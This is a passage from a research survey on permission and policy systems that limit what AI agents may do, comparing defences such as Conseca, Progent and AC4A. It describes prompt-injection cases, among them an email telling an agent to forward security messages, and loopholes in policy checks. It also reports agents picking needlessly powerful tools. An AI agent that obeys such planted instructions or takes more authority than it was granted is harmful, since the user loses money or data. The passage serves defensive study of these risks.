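In *AC4A* (2026), a user writes a request such as "grant access to calendar for July", a model turns it into a formal permission, and the user can edit the permission before adding it. Two permissions may overlap, and deleting one leaves the shared part in force, so a user who later changes her mind may revoke less access than she intended.

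#### Policies from trusted text

A model can write a policy without help from the user, but it must not read the attacker's text while doing so. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system built on this principle. Its policy model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions, and other material the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and email addresses. It then writes limits on each tool's arguments, with a reason for each, and ordinary code enforces the limits.

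For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca's policy let the agent send mail only from the user's own address, only to colleagues, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbade deletion altogether. The prototype's agent then tried 20 tasks with different policies:

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average | Blocked unwanted email forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
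| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbidding all changes | 0 | Yes |
| Written by Conseca for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

In a test of Conseca, an email in the agent's mailbox contained an instruction to forward messages about security problems. Conseca's policies permitted this only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and its designers wrote the tasks, but it shows that a fixed policy can't account for the same forwarding being right for one request and wrong for another.

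Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two basic limits. A policy can be only as good as the model's understanding of the user, and the model can't predict actions that depend on material it isn't allowed to read. When paying an invoice, for example, Conseca could specify the payee from the firm's records but not the amount of 430 euros, which appears only in the invoice.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, handles this by updating the policy during the task. For Mara's original request, with its 500-euro limit, it might work as follows:

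1. A model reads her request and the list of tools, and writes a first policy that allows payments of up to 500 euros to the supplier.
2. After the agent reads the invoice, a model proposes a new policy. This model also reads the invoice, so the invoice could mislead it.
3. A solver, a program that can prove statements about such rules, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't.
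4. If it wouldn't, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Lowering the cap to 430 euros passes this check. Adding another account or raising the cap to 4,800 euros requires approval.

With GPT-4o, the first policy alone cut the success rate of the AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%. With updates on and every expansion approved automatically, the rate was 1.0%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so Mara would have few to review.

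Progent's check has the same gap as the signed tokens, because the solver would accept a change that narrows the policy in a harmful way, such as by allowing only the attacker's account. Shi and colleagues also warn that an ambiguous request can produce too broad a policy from the start. Surapani and colleagues raise a similar concern about PAuth, which divides a request into parts and derives a grant for each, because a manipulated prompt may contain a broader part than the user intended.

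*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that one policy for a whole task can't give different authority to two agents in a chain. Progent can run separately for each subagent, but its multi-agent test used one policy for the whole team, so that setup had the same limitation as Silverlock's shared ceiling.

Users would also need a way to correct a grant after the task begins. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. None of the systems combined low user effort, formally grounded rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model.

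### Measuring excess and missing permission

An attack test shows only what an agent did, so it can miss an excessive permission that a better attack could exploit. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore tested whether each defence would allow calls that the agent had never made. In one banking task, the agent must read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. A good defence allows that change but blocks calls that would set the rent to 0.01 or redirect a different standing payment to a stranger.

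They generated 10,471 such questions from AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. The excess figures below count dangerous calls more heavily than harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or judged the calls:

| Defence | Excess permission left open | Necessary calls allowed | Change in tasks completed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured |
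| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 |
| Permission Assistant (a model that predicts the user's decision) | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 |
| Exact list, written from the benchmark's answers | 0.2% | 91% | Not measured |

The last row shows that someone who already knows the correct calls can write a grant that allows most of the necessary calls and almost no others. The software can enforce a precise grant, so most of the excess authority in the other rows comes from the difficulty of working out what to grant.

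The rent task illustrates both kinds of error. Progent and AC4A allowed the correct change, but would also have let the agent set the rent to zero. CaMeL refused the wrong amounts, but also refused the correct one. Amounts that come from an outsider's document seem as hard for these systems to handle as they are for Mara.

The middle four defences are too close on excess permission to rank firmly. When Sharma and colleagues repeated identical requests, each defence gave the same answer on about 91 to 98% of the calls, so Mara could type the same sentence on two days and get two slightly different grants.

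Letting the working agent choose its own access is no better. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which six of eleven agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) tries to train models to avoid this. Such training could reduce mistakes within a grant but wouldn't set the grant's limits.

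### Whether language can carry authority

Some researchers conclude from this that ordinary language is too vague to carry authority at all. A sentence leaves most fields of a grant open, and people who read it carefully disagree about the rest. If words confer authority, the system will sometimes obey instructions that a stranger has planted through prompt injection. Agents also lose restrictions when they restate them, as the teams in *MasDrift* did. On this view, authority should come only from acts that software can recognise, such as picking an invoice or approving an exact payment. The sentence then tells the agent what to do with authority it already has, so a misunderstanding can make the agent use that authority badly but can't give it more.

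Others think that fixed grants can't capture purpose, so a model has to use judgement within them. Paying the supplier 430 euros is right if Mara owes the money but wrong if she paid last week, although the call is identical. A designer could add fields for that, for broken goods and for disputed bills, and end up with a rule as complicated as the one for opening files at Tymshare. Tsai and Bagdasarian make the same point about deleting an email, which can be appropriate or not depending on its content and the user's goal. An employer explains what she wants and expects her bookkeeper to notice when something is wrong, rather than providing a list of permitted arguments.

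Both camps can cite one of Pochampally's results. When the right decision followed from a written rule, the three models tested got 97.3 to 100% right, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. People who distrust language can argue that the models did well because somebody had made the authority explicit. But the rules were in ordinary English, and rewriting them in a structured form brought no reliable improvement. Precise English may therefore work well for stating a rule, at least when nobody is trying to deceive the model, as was the case in these tests.

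Both positions are compatible with letting a model that works inside a grant decline a payment that looks wrong, since this can only reduce the damage. They disagree about whether a model may write the root grant from a sentence without any further act by the user. For payments and for sinks outside the firm, the case against this looks stronger, because one wrong field is enough for a theft and Mara can confirm the exact details in a few seconds. For reading the firm's own files, a model's guess is often good enough, provided that the agent has nowhere harmful to send what it reads.

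A direct test would have real users record what they meant to permit with their own requests before seeing any proposal from an agent. Other people who know each user's work would then write a grant from the request, and so would several models. If the people's grants matched the user's intentions and the models' didn't, better models could fix the errors. If the people also got it wrong, the request lacks the necessary information, and only a question, a default or a choice by the user can supply it.

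A second experiment could measure how much purpose matters once a grant is exact. Researchers would give agents a correct grant for each task, let attackers adapt to it, and count the harmful actions the grant still allowed. People who favour fixed grants could treat a model's judgement as a minor extra if there were very few, but would otherwise have to explain what else could stop a second payment of a bill that Mara has already settled. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria for such comparisons, and suggest also measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users. A firm that pays invoices could start by recording each request with the grant derived from it and every refusal or correction that followed.
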